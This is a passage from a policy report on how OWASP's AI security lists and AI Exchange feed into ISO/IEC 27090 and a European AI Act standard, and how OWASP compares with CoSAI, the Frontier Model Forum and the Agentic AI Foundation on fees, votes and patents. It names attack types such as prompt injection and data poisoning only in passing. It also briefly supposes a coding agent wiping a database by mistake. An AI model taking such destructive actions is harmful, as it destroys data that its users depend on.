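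A small hospital may not be able to afford full testing of its own. For penetration testing, the Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that hospitals with few resources rely on a supplier's recent independent report and do limited tests of their own connections. The supplier could then spread the cost of the main test over many customers. The hospital would still need to check that the report used the same edition of the OWASP list and a similar set-up. Alternatively, it could cite OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), whose requirements are already written for testing.

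### Whether to rely on a list that others can change

The most obvious argument for citing the Top 10 is that it is free. A rural hospital and its smallest supplier can both read it and discuss it in terms that the rest of the industry understands. Volunteers also keep it current. In the three years to August 2026, they published three editions of the LLM list and a separate list for agents. An agency that wrote its own list might well produce a worse one, and would have to keep revising it at public expense.

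The main objection to using the lists as a standard is that the public didn't elect the people who write them, and several of those people work for companies that sell AI security. A ministry or hospital can comment on a draft like anyone else, but it has no vote and nowhere to appeal. Regulators, by contrast, usually have to consult the people their rules affect and answer to a legislature.

This objection has little force against a recommendation. An agency that recommends the list remains responsible for its advice and can withdraw it, and a reader who disagrees can use ATLAS. The objection is stronger against a rule that adopts whatever OWASP publishes next, as the card industry's rules appeared to do in 2009. Under such a rule, the buyer agrees to text that nobody has written yet. A security vendor's employee who helped to add an entry could raise testing costs for every hospital with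 such a clause. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this with the LLM list, but judging by the official documents, few contracts would have made it worthwhile.

Fixing the edition removes that danger but creates a smaller one, since a fixed list goes out of date. A three-year contract signed in October 2023 and tied to that month's list would never have required a test for system prompt leakage, which got its own entry a year later. As a compromise, the update term in the new clause requires the supplier to report what changed and lets the hospital decide whether the change is worth paying for. A reference that changes over time, such as the joint guidance's "up-to-date risk taxonomies", is fine in advice but doesn't belong in a contract.

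A buyer can write requirements for the few risks that matter most to it directly into a contract, without citing the list. For example, the UK Government's rule that a person must review any destructive or irreversible action before it happens fits in one sentence, and a new edition of the list can't change its meaning.

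## The OWASP AI Exchange and formal standards

Volunteer guidance can also reach companies through formal standards. The AI Exchange, OWASP's other flagship AI project, gives its text to the committees behind ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security published in October 2026, and a draft European standard for the EU's AI Act. There is good evidence that the Exchange contributed to both, but far less about how much of its text they contain.

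### A guide to every kind of AI

Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at the Dutch consultancy Software Improvement Group (SIG), started the project as the AI Security and Privacy Guide in October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. According to CIO Influence's *Advancing AI Security Together The Mission of OWASP AI Exchange*, it drew on SIG's own threat model, so like both Top 10 lists, it began with material from inside a company.

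The OWASP AI Exchange is 383 pages long, according to its home page. Anyone can propose an edit on GitHub, but people must apply to become authors, and the project screens them. Contributors may not promote commercial tools, and they must disclose any connection to an article or tool they cite. They must also label work that AI materially helped to produce, which would have included Steve Wilson's ChatGPT draft of the LLM Top 10.

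The OWASP AI Exchange counts more than 170 authors, but its contributors' page credits 83 people from 25 countries. The lower figure probably better reflects who wrote the text, though some of the 83 made only small edits. Van der Veer is the lead editor and runs the project with two others. The *AI Exchange Charter* sets out aims and scope but no voting procedure, so the wording seems to depend on the editors' judgement. The GenAI Security Project, by contrast, has written rules about who votes.

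The Exchange tries to cover every threat to an AI system rather than rank risks. It sorts threats by how the attacker gets in: through the system's input, during development, or by breaking into the running system. Readers answer questions about their own system to find out which threats apply, then look up the controls for each one. A hospital with a model that reads X-rays would get little from the LLM Top 10, because the model doesn't process language. The Exchange would direct the hospital to the threats of poisoned training scans, images altered to cause a wrong reading, and model theft.

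The OWASP AI Exchange, one of the two flagship projects, covers the fundamentals for all AI, including privacy, in one continuous text. The other, the GenAI Security Project, publishes separate documents on generative AI. The Exchange recommends the GenAI project's Top 10 to anyone who wants a quick introduction to the risks of language models. In practice, the projects overlap. Both cover prompt injection and AI agents, and Rock Lambros, who co-led the 2026 LLM Top 10, has also contributed to the Exchange.

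The Exchange uses CC0, which lets anyone reuse any part without permission, while the GenAI project uses a share-alike licence. CEN-CENELEC reserves all rights in its standards, so it could hardly accept share-alike text without a separate agreement. CC0 removes that obstacle, but it also lets a standards body use OWASP's words without credit.

### How a text becomes a formal standard

National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, decide what becomes a formal standard. They send experts to a working group, which drafts the text, and then vote and comment on successive drafts.

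Work on the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022. The ballot on a committee draft closed on 21 March 2024. According to the ISO/IEC status record, the ballot on the next version, the enquiry draft, ended on 10 July 2025. The final draft followed in March 2026, and ISO/IEC (2026) published the standard on 14 October.

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the European standards for the AI Act. The standards bodies of about 25 countries hold the decision-making power, according to a slide by Hallensleben (2025), who then chaired the committee. At the Enquiry stage, these bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment on a draft, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith's account of a related standard. They normally vote again on the finished text, in a Formal Vote. Once it passes, every member of CEN and CENELEC must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

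An outside organisation can take part through a liaison. OWASP applied for one in January 2024, and the European countries approved it after a six-week vote, according to van der Veer's (2024) *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* for OWASP's board. For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP can read the group's documents, submit text and attend its meetings, but it has no vote. Smith counts 17 liaison organisations in JTC 21.

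The liaison also improved the standing of the volunteers' work. Until then, only van der Veer, who represented the Netherlands, had brought OWASP's text to the committee. He told the board that some participants had questioned OWASP's status because it was not an official standards organisation. With the liaison, he expected them to stop treating its text as "something that Rob and his team have been preparing". OWASP also has a liaison with ISO, managed by a separate working group, according to OWASP (2026).

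### What the Exchange submitted

The earliest claim of success dates from February 2024, when van der Veer wrote in slides for a talk, *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (2024), that JTC 21 had adopted the Exchange's content "verbatim" for the AI Act. The committee may well have copied it into a working draft, but the liaison wasn't yet in place, and more than two years of drafting remained before the public Enquiry.

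A year later, van der Veer (2025) told the board in *OWASP's role in standardization* that the Exchange's security framework had gone into both standards. The working group had approved the European text, which went to the European Commission and the EU countries for consultation on 7 February. He proposed announcing in a press release that OWASP "leads the way" in pragmatic standards, and board members liked the idea.

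The formal Enquiry on that draft CEN-CENELEC standard, *prEN 18282*, began on 7 May 2026. Its listing gives August 2025 as the due date for this stage, so it was more than eight months late.

The Exchange's contributors page credits 17 people with reviewing the European standard in summer 2026. They include employees of OpenAI, the banks BNP Paribas and UBS, and the security company Straiker. Nine of the 17 are based in the United States. European countries vote on the standard, but people from anywhere can help write the comments that OWASP submits.

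Those comments may have come too late for the first edition. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the AI standards. They asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. They also allowed a draft to skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry goes well. In that case, the committee will deal with comments from the Enquiry in the next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. If prEN 18282 takes this route, companies will have to work with a text close to the one sent out in May 2026, and the 17 reviewers will have contributed mainly to the next version.

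### Whether it shaped the standards

The Exchange's home page says that the guide "shaped" both ISO/IEC 27090 and the European draft. Its overview page claims that the Exchange contributed 70 pages to each.

Those figures can only describe what the volunteers submitted. The enquiry draft of the international standard had 46 pages, according to the sales listing for ISO/IEC (2025). DIN (2026) lists the European draft at 57 pages, and its table of contents shows that the clauses with the requirements take up about 26. The committees must have condensed or dropped much of any 70-page submission. EXIN, which sells an exam based on the guide, puts the contribution to the European standard at "40+ pages". Neither source explains how it counted.

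The standards bodies' own documents don't settle whether OWASP contributed. The foreword to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) credits JTC 21's cybersecurity working group and names no outside contributors. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), an independent description of the published international standard, doesn't mention OWASP either. These omissions are weak evidence against a contribution, since standards normally credit the committee and CC0 requires no acknowledgement.

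The contents are a better guide to OWASP's influence. Much of the vocabulary, such as data poisoning and evasion, was common among researchers before the Exchange existed, so its use is not evidence of that influence. Nor are the European draft's main headings, which come from Article 15(5) of the AI Act. That article lists the kinds of attack to address and calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them.

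Other features look more like the Exchange's work. Van der Veer's 2024 slides included two less familiar threats: injection attacks contained in a model's output, and leaks of what users type into a model. The international standard covers "output injection", and the European draft defines "model input theft". The slides also had a table that sorted threats by life-cycle stage and asset at risk, and an annex to the international standard does the same. The European draft credits some of its definitions, including those of data poisoning and model theft, to the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so text given to one committee could also reach the other.

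These similarities make a real contribution likely, but they aren't enough to distinguish OWASP's influence from van der Veer's own. He worked on both standards as an expert, and the Software Improvement Group's *Rob van der Veer* profile lists him as an elected co-editor of the European one. Nearly every statement about the Exchange's influence comes from him, his project, his employer or a company that sells his course. It is therefore fair to say that the Exchange contributed to the standards, but the stronger claim that it shaped them is plausible but unconfirmed.

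Work on the European standard may also have influenced the Exchange. The Exchange's roadmap includes a task, "EU AI Act Flow Back", to add the research its volunteers did for the standard to the guide. A passage that appears in both documents may therefore not have originated in the Exchange.

Only the committee's drafts and comments could show who proposed what, and outsiders can't see most of them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request on 27 November for more openness in this process. If the request succeeds, outsiders may be able to check claims like the Exchange's.

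### Time, price and legal effect

| | AI Exchange | ISO/IEC 27090 | European draft, prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Updated continuously | Published after about four years | Publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Length | 383 pages | 46 pages in the 2025 draft | 57 pages |
| Price | Free | From €233.60 for the final draft | From €149.80 |
| Who approves the text | The project's editors | National standards bodies | National standards bodies |
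| Legal effect | None | None by itself | A legal presumption, if the EU cites it |

Volunteers can add a new kind of attack to the Exchange as soon as the editors accept it. The first LLM Top 10 took about two months. A formal standard takes years because dozens of national bodies have to read it, comment and agree, and much of its authority comes from that agreement. Several members of the European committee warned that the new shortcuts could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

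In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The reforms would let other standards organisations contribute and let the EU make wider use of specifications from outside the formal system. This might give OWASP a more direct route, but only if the EU accepted it as a standards organisation, which some committee members had doubted.

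The price matters most to small firms. A three-person startup can read the whole Exchange for free and copy any of it into its own manual. It would have to pay about €150 to read the European draft, and it couldn't republish it. The ideas volunteers contributed to the standard remain free in the Exchange, but the standard's exact wording is what counts in law.

A harmonised standard is one that the Commission requests in support of an EU law. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities presume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method satisfies the law. For example, the AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk. If a firm that sells such software follows prEN 18282 after citation, a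 regulator will start by assuming that its cybersecurity meets Article 15(5), which the regulator would not do if the firm followed the AI Exchange instead, however carefully.

The EU has not yet cited the standard, and publication in January won't be enough by itself. The duties for high-risk systems like this one start on 2 December 2027, and others follow in August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). If the standard comes out on time, companies will have less than eleven months to apply it before the December deadline.

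The draft demands more of providers than an awareness document does. A provider has to identify the threats to its system, choose measures against them, test the system and document the results. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance but does not have this legal effect. IsecT says the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats, and criticises it for concentrating on deliberate attacks while largely ignoring accidents and insiders. By that account, the standard would mostly not cover a coding agent that wiped a database by mistake.

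Neither standard replaces the more detailed OWASP guides. The European draft's clause on threats to generative AI, which starts on page 35, is less than two pages long. The 2026 LLM Top 10 has 122 pages on the same subject. A company that builds chatbots could use the standard to meet its legal duty and the guides to work out what to do.

### What sponsors are offered

The OWASP AI Exchange's sponsor page lists three benefits, including the chance to "participate in the development of global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations". A reader could take this to mean that companies can buy influence over standards, including one that will have legal effect.

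The page doesn't explain what the benefit involves. The charter comes closest, calling the project's position "altruistic" and describing its purpose as "to drive standards" rather than to set one. Anyone can contribute without paying, and a sponsor can't buy a vote in JTC 21 because OWASP doesn't have one. The offer may just be an inflated description of what any volunteer can already do.

A sponsor could still have a channel into the working group, because the liaison lets van der Veer invite members of his team to its meetings or send them in his place, and one of them could be a sponsor's employee. The page's gold sponsor is apparently Straiker, although the page spells it "Straker". The contributors' page credits a Straiker employee with "massive editor work" on the guide's controls, and the same employee was one of the 17 reviewers of the European draft. Straiker sells protection for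 AI agents and would benefit from a standard that required more of it, although the employee's work may be no more than generous help from a well-qualified engineer.

The project could remove most of the doubt by rewriting that line on the sponsor page and publishing the comments it submits, along with each author's employer. National standards bodies would still decide what to accept, and they would know where each commenter works.

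### The certification

On 3 September 2026 EXIN, a Dutch certification company, launched an exam for people who work in AI security, with the Exchange as its main textbook. Candidates have 90 minutes to answer 40 questions and need 26 correct answers (65%) to pass. The exam certifies a person's knowledge and is not evidence that a product is secure.

The certification belongs to EXIN, although van der Veer designed the course. In EXIN's press release *Who in your organization is qualified to secure your AI?* (2026), he explains that the knowledge was already free but people had no way to show they understood it. EXIN adds that OWASP knew about the certification but doesn't endorse any certification provider.

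The explanation is reasonable. Employers hiring for this work have few ways to check what a candidate knows, and free study material keeps the exam open to people who can't afford a course. But EXIN's marketing relies on van der Veer's public role. EXIN's *The AI security certification the market will ask for* advertises a link to the "co-editor of the Act's security standard" and urges people to get certified "before the market makes it mandatory". EXIN's page for training companies promises a course "designed by the founder of the standard it is built on".

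The OWASP AI Exchange is inconsistent about its status as a standard. Its charter says it doesn't aim to set one, but its overview page says it is "effectively and informally" becoming "the standard in AI security".

Van der Veer edits the guide, co-edits the European standard and designed a commercial course based on the guide. The course becomes more useful the closer the standard stays to the guide. There is no sign that this overlap has affected the drafting, and he was working on both texts long before the exam existed. The national bodies can also reject his wording. EXIN has no monopoly, because CC0 allows any competitor to write its own exam from the guide without permission.

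## The Coalition for Secure AI and other fee-funded consortia compared with OWASP

Sponsoring OWASP's work on generative AI doesn't give a company a vote, but sponsoring the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which works on much of the same problem, does. Under CoSAI's written rules, though, anyone can contribute without paying, and its drafts are public.

### Who started the coalition

Google published guidance called the Secure AI Framework in 2023 and spent about a year bringing other companies together, according to Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. The coalition launched on 18 July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, a standards consortium with no connection to OWASP. OASIS (2024) named Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as the founding premier sponsors. Google's longer list of founding members also includes Amazon,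 Cisco and the large language model developers Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI.

In its charter, CoSAI (2024) complained that developers faced a "patchwork of guidelines and standards", much as Steve Wilson had found no well-organised resource in 2023. The charter covers attacks such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. It excludes misinformation, hallucinations, bias, hateful content and the use of AI to write malware or phishing messages. The coalition thus avoided an argument that has continued over the LLM Top 10 since its first draft. OWASP ranks misinformation seventh in the 2026 edition.

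The coalition can't easily expand its scope, because OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022) allow a project's board to clarify or narrow the scope but not to widen it. The restriction reassures sponsors, because they make certain promises about their patents within that scope when they join the board.

### What a fee buys

CoSAI's *Join Us* page lists these annual dues:

| Sponsor | Annual dues |
|---|---|
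| Premier | $70,000 |
| General, 2,000 or more employees | $31,500 |
| General, 500–1,999 employees | $19,000 |
| General, 100–499 employees | $12,500 |
| General, 10–99 employees | $6,300 |
| General, fewer than 10 employees | $2,600 |
| Nonprofit trade associations, universities and some government agencies | $1,300 |

Each sponsor may appoint one member of the governing board, and each organisation has one vote. A premier sponsor therefore pays about 27 times as much as a firm with nine employees for the same vote. The board sets the coalition's strategy and budget, approves its official publications and decides whether to submit any of them to ISO.

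A company with 5,000 employees pays $31,500 for a vote in the Coalition for Secure AI, or $35,000 for gold sponsorship of OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which brings publicity but no vote. A company with 50 employees pays the coalition $6,300, less than OWASP's lowest listed rate.

A technical steering committee below the board oversees the working groups. According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, it consists of sponsors' representatives and appointed members from universities, nonprofits and governments. The committee sends one voting representative to the board. If 45 sponsors filled their board seats, that person would have one of 46 votes, and might well work for a sponsor too. Both bodies have co-chairs from large companies. CoSAI lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco for the board, and J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic for the committee.

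The coalition is stricter about solicitation than OWASP's GenAI Security Project. In its rules for the technical committee, CoSAI (2024) bans solicitation at all meetings, webinars and other events. The OWASP project offers joint webinars to its sponsors as a benefit.

### How an outsider changes the text

Suppose a hospital developer wants both groups to warn readers about agents that can delete patient records. At OWASP, the developer can suggest wording on Slack or GitHub without signing anything.

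At the coalition, the developer can comment freely but must sign a contributor licence agreement before submitting new text. A developer who represents the hospital also needs the hospital's signature, and OASIS must decline the contribution without it. Getting the hospital's lawyers to sign could easily take longer than writing the warning.

A maintainer, one of the people who edit the coalition's documents, then reviews the proposed text. The hospital's developer could become a maintainer, because maintainers don't have to work for a sponsor. But the board has the final say on official publications, and the hospital has no vote on the board unless it pays. The developer would have no binding vote at OWASP either, but could earn one by leading an approved initiative.

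The coalition's approval process is also slower by design. Its board must give contributors at least 14 days' notice before it votes on an official release. A formal specification needs the same notice, a ballot of at least seven days and more than a simple majority, so approval takes at least three weeks even if everyone agrees. Under OWASP's lazy consensus, a proposal can pass in 72 hours.

In return, outsiders get a better record of what happened. OASIS requires its projects to hold technical discussions on publicly visible tools, and it archives those discussions. Anyone shut out of a meeting or decision can appeal to the administrator of OASIS's projects. The OWASP GenAI Security Project holds most of its management discussions on Slack and occasionally moves sensitive ones to a private list. However, no rule can entirely prevent company representatives at the coalition from settling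 a matter privately before they discuss it in public.

### The patent promise and its limits

The signatures exist mainly because of patents. A patent owner can stop others from using a method even if the text describing it is free to copy. Suppose a security company patents a way to check an agent's tool calls and helps write the method into a specification. Without a prior commitment, the company could wait until many platforms had built the check and then demand payment.

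Under OASIS's rules, contributors promise not to enforce their patents against anyone who implements the parts they contributed. Organisations on the board make the same promise for the whole specification, including parts that others wrote. A company that quits the board remains bound for drafts approved more than seven days before it left. It can withdraw the promise only from someone who accuses it of infringing a patent through the same work.

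These promises apply only to documents the board has approved as project specifications. An ordinary release carries only the licences and agreements that came with its contributions. The coalition publishes its documents under CC BY 4.0, which lets people reuse the text with credit but doesn't license patents. A reader of one of its advisory papers therefore gets no more protection than a reader of the LLM Top 10.

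The governance rules of OWASP's project contain no patent terms. This hardly matters for a list of risks, because describing a risk doesn't infringe a patent. It matters more for the Agent Control Standard, the specification the project received in 2026, because platform makers have to implement it. The standard's MIT licence doesn't mention patents.

### What the coalition has published

The charter called for a survey paper from each of three working groups by the end of 2024 and a media event in early 2025. OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) announced principles for securing AI agents and a framework for defenders, meant to help companies decide where to invest as attackers begin to use AI. By then the coalition had more than 45 partner organisations, and Intel was apparently no longer a premier sponsor.

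OWASP's LLM Top 10 warns that a third party's model may be flawed or malicious, while the coalition's working group on supply chains wants to extend SLSA, an existing method of recording how software was built, to AI models. A hospital that downloads a model could then check who trained it and whether anyone has altered it since. Tests like Maiorano's can't detect this kind of weakness.

By July 2026 the coalition had a fourth working group, on the secure design of AI agents, and had published a "Risk Map" with tools for identifying and reducing AI security risks. These publications are closer to engineering than a Top 10 list is, but they are harder to cite in a sentence, which may limit how far they spread.

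### The Frontier Model Forum, a club for AI developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It works on severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its work only partly overlaps with OWASP's, but it is a useful comparison because it has the most restrictive membership of the groups considered here.

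According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, members must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, so a security vendor or a hospital can't join, however much it offers to pay. Members must also have review processes that can delay or suspend a model's release, and must support the forum financially for at least three years. The page doesn't list a price.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them work in policy or public affairs. The forum had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before, and spent more than half of its budget on programmes in both years. The report lists nine short briefs and four technical reports. Outside experts joined the forum's working group on biological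 risks.

The forum's best argument for exclusivity is the agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If one company finds a trick that defeats the safeguards on several companies' models, it can warn the others before attackers learn of it. Posting the same warning in a Slack channel that anyone can join would be reckless. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell how much the companies share, or how quickly.

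### The Agentic AI Foundation, where eight companies hold the top seats

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, maintains shared software and protocols for AI agents. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each contributed a project when the foundation launched in December 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The best known is Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI applications to connect to tools and data.

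The Agentic AI Foundation charges existing Linux Foundation members $350,000 a year for platinum membership, $200,000 for gold, and $5,000 to $75,000 for silver, depending on their size. Companies new to the Linux Foundation pay more. Approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies can join free as non-voting associates.

Each platinum member is guaranteed a seat on the governing board, but the foundation allows only eight platinum members and has no places left. mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* lists the eight as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members elect a shared representative, who in February 2026 was Zhong Wu of Shopify (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*).

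The technical committee has eight members, one from each platinum member. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Project proposals*, a new project needs at least five of their votes, a majority, and then the board's approval. Nalley, who works for AWS and chairs the board, wrote that the foundation's job is to keep these technologies from "the proprietary control of a few companies", though a rival can't buy a ninth seat on the committee.

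The power of those eight has limits. Anyone may watch the committee's meetings, held every two weeks. The foundation also left MCP's existing maintainers in charge of the protocol, so a platinum seat gives a member more influence over which projects the foundation accepts than over the details of MCP.

### The rules side by side

| | OWASP GenAI Security Project | CoSAI | Frontier Model Forum | Agentic AI Foundation |
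|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Anyone | Anyone may contribute; organisations pay to be sponsors | Developers or large-scale deployers of frontier models | Organisations that pay; approved nonprofits and public bodies free |
| What money buys | Publicity | A board seat and publicity | Membership, for firms that qualify | Platinum: a board seat. Gold: a share in electing one |
| Who has a binding vote | The project's board, core team and initiative leads | One person per sponsor and one from the technical committee | Apparently the board, with one person from each of six firms | Platinum members and elected gold representation |
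| Who may read drafts | Anyone on GitHub; much discussion is on Slack | Anyone | Members and invited experts, as far as its report shows | Anyone, for MCP |
| Patent terms | None in its governance rules | A promise not to sue, for approved specifications | None in its membership terms | MCP's Apache 2.0 licence includes patent rights from contributors |
| Paid staff | The OWASP Foundation's staff give support; volunteers write | OASIS staff handle administration | Yes, with an executive director | Yes, including a chief technology officer |
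| Start to first publication | About ten weeks, to version 1.0 of the LLM Top 10 | Five months planned; guidance out within a year | About a year, to a security brief in July 2024 | Seven weeks, to an extension of MCP |

The entries in the last row aren't directly comparable, because a ranked list, a policy brief and a software extension need different amounts of work. All three groups also had earlier work to build on. The coalition spent a year preparing before its launch. The foundation's first product, which lets tools display interactive pages inside a chat, built on software that OpenAI and volunteers had already written. OWASP started with Wilson's draft and the format of the web Top 10. Paying members evidently don't have to slow a group down, and groups seem to move fastest when they have something to start from and a narrow task.

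### Fees and votes don't have to go together

The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, is another Linux Foundation group that charges its members. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) lets anyone take part in OpenSSF's technical work, member or not. Active contributors elect one member of its governing board and six of the nine members of its technical council, which decides which projects to start. Employees of related companies can't cast more than two votes on either body.

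In some ways this gives contributors more power than they have at OWASP's project, where existing leaders choose new ones and no rule limits the votes of one company's employees. But OpenSSF's board meets in private, and premier members appoint their own representatives to it. OpenSSF's contributors have real power over technical work but much less over money.

OWASP and the coalition could both adopt the contributors' election and the company limit without changing whether they charge fees. Election rules need a definition of an active contributor, which OWASP's project has never published, but that is a small obstacle. A more serious objection is that contributors' elections favour employers who can pay many people to contribute, which is a good reason to introduce the company limit at the same time.

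### The case for an open project

Students and self-taught programmers can correct an OWASP entry without paying a fee, getting an employer's permission or signing a legal agreement. They may notice problems that sponsors' employees miss. This openness also let the LLM project attract hundreds of people in a few weeks.

Supporters of OWASP also point out that its guidance is free. This is an advantage over formal standards, which readers usually have to buy, but not over the coalition's documents. OASIS promises permanent free access to its projects' material, and the coalition's CC BY licence places fewer conditions on people who adapt its documents than OWASP's share-alike licence does.

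An open project also avoids formally linking votes to money. A small charity that distrusts AI vendors may accept guidance more easily from OWASP than from a board where those vendors each have a seat. However, vendors also influence OWASP through their staff, and at the coalition the charity can at least look up which companies have votes.

### The case for fees

Consortium fees bring in far more money than OWASP's projects usually get. In July 2025, OASIS named at least ten premier sponsors of the coalition, which would together pay $700,000 a year at the current rate. The Agentic AI Foundation's eight platinum memberships cost a total of $2.8 million a year at the listed price. All of OWASP's projects together received about $500,000 in donations in 2025.

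With that money, a group can employ people to finish dull but necessary work. The Agentic AI Foundation's chief technology officer is responsible for its technical output, whereas an OWASP initiative may end if its leader steps down and nobody replaces them. Staff can also take over work when a partner closes. The Frontier Model Forum supports a $12 million research fund that another nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, originally managed. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the forum took over the fund and awarded more than $5.2 million in grants that November.

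Fees don't guarantee continuity, since sponsors can leave. OASIS has planned for this better than most volunteer projects have. If a project's board has no chair for 180 days, OASIS may close the board, but the documents stay public and the remaining maintainers can keep working on them.

The consortia's supporters can also point to the AI laboratories' participation. OpenAI and Anthropic worked together on the MCP extension that both then built into their products. Laboratory employees have helped OWASP too. An OpenAI employee helped the AI Exchange review the European standard, and two members of Microsoft's AI red team reviewed the Agentic Top 10. But an employee who reviews a document usually can't commit the employer to anything. Members of the consortia have agreed to share vulnerabilities and give up some patent claims, and OWASP has no comparable way to bind a company.

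This argument for fee-funded groups is strong when the work is a protocol or specification that competing companies have to implement. It is much weaker for a list of risks, which depends more on wide experience and honest disagreement than on corporate endorsement.

### Who uses the results

Membership figures show how many organisations wanted to join a group, which depends on its price and entry rules. They don't show how many follow its guidance. OWASP's GenAI project had announced 28 sponsors by March 2026. The Coalition for Secure AI had more than 45 partners in July 2025. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members in October, including NIST, which joined as an associate. The Frontier Model Forum has six members because it admits so few kinds of company.

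A fairer measure for all four is whether people who had no part in the work use it. There is good evidence that they use OWASP's. Security agencies in several countries recommend its lists or give them as examples, and an American health industry council organises its controls under OWASP's headings.

ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Visual Studio Code support the Agentic AI Foundation's MCP extension. Their makers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Block and Microsoft, are all platinum members of the foundation. This is impressive evidence of agreement between competitors, but not of use outside the membership. MCP itself has many outside users, but it was already popular before the foundation existed, so its success is little evidence of what fee-funded governance can achieve.

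The evidence for the coalition is thinner. Its most popular working group repository on GitHub, the one on agents, had 120 stars (bookmarks) in July 2026. That is modest for a group with such well-known members, though a security manager can follow a guide without visiting GitHub. The forum's fund helped pay for a test of AI models' knowledge of virology. The forum offers the test to companies, regulators and academic researchers, but its annual report doesn't name any that have used it.

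By this measure OWASP has the best-documented outside use, partly because it published first and a list of ten is easy to cite. The consortia report mainly on their members and output, so their guidance may have more outside readers than these figures show.

### Contact between OWASP and the coalition

In its charter, the coalition named five groups it hoped to work with in order to avoid duplication: OpenSSF, the AI Alliance, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum. It didn't name OWASP, whose LLM Top 10 was then almost a year old and covered several of the same attacks. OWASP's governance rules for the GenAI project don't mention the coalition either. But the charter leaves the details of cooperation to the working groups, so their members may have cooperated informally.

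OWASP's GenAI project and the Coalition for Secure AI share backers. Palo Alto Networks and Snyk were among the GenAI project's first eleven sponsors and were also premier sponsors of the coalition by July 2025. Engineers from Cisco, which co-chairs the coalition's board, served on the panel that reviewed the Agentic Top 10. Both groups now write about the security of agents, as does the Agentic AI Foundation, which has a working group on security and privacy, so the same companies may be paying all three for the same advice.

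OWASP can adapt the coalition's documents if it gives credit. The coalition can cite the Top 10 but can't adapt its text under the coalition's usual licence without permission, because OASIS's list of approved licences includes no share-alike Creative Commons licence. The AI Exchange is easier to reuse because its CC0 terms are on OASIS's list, although whoever submitted the text would still have to sign the coalition's agreement.
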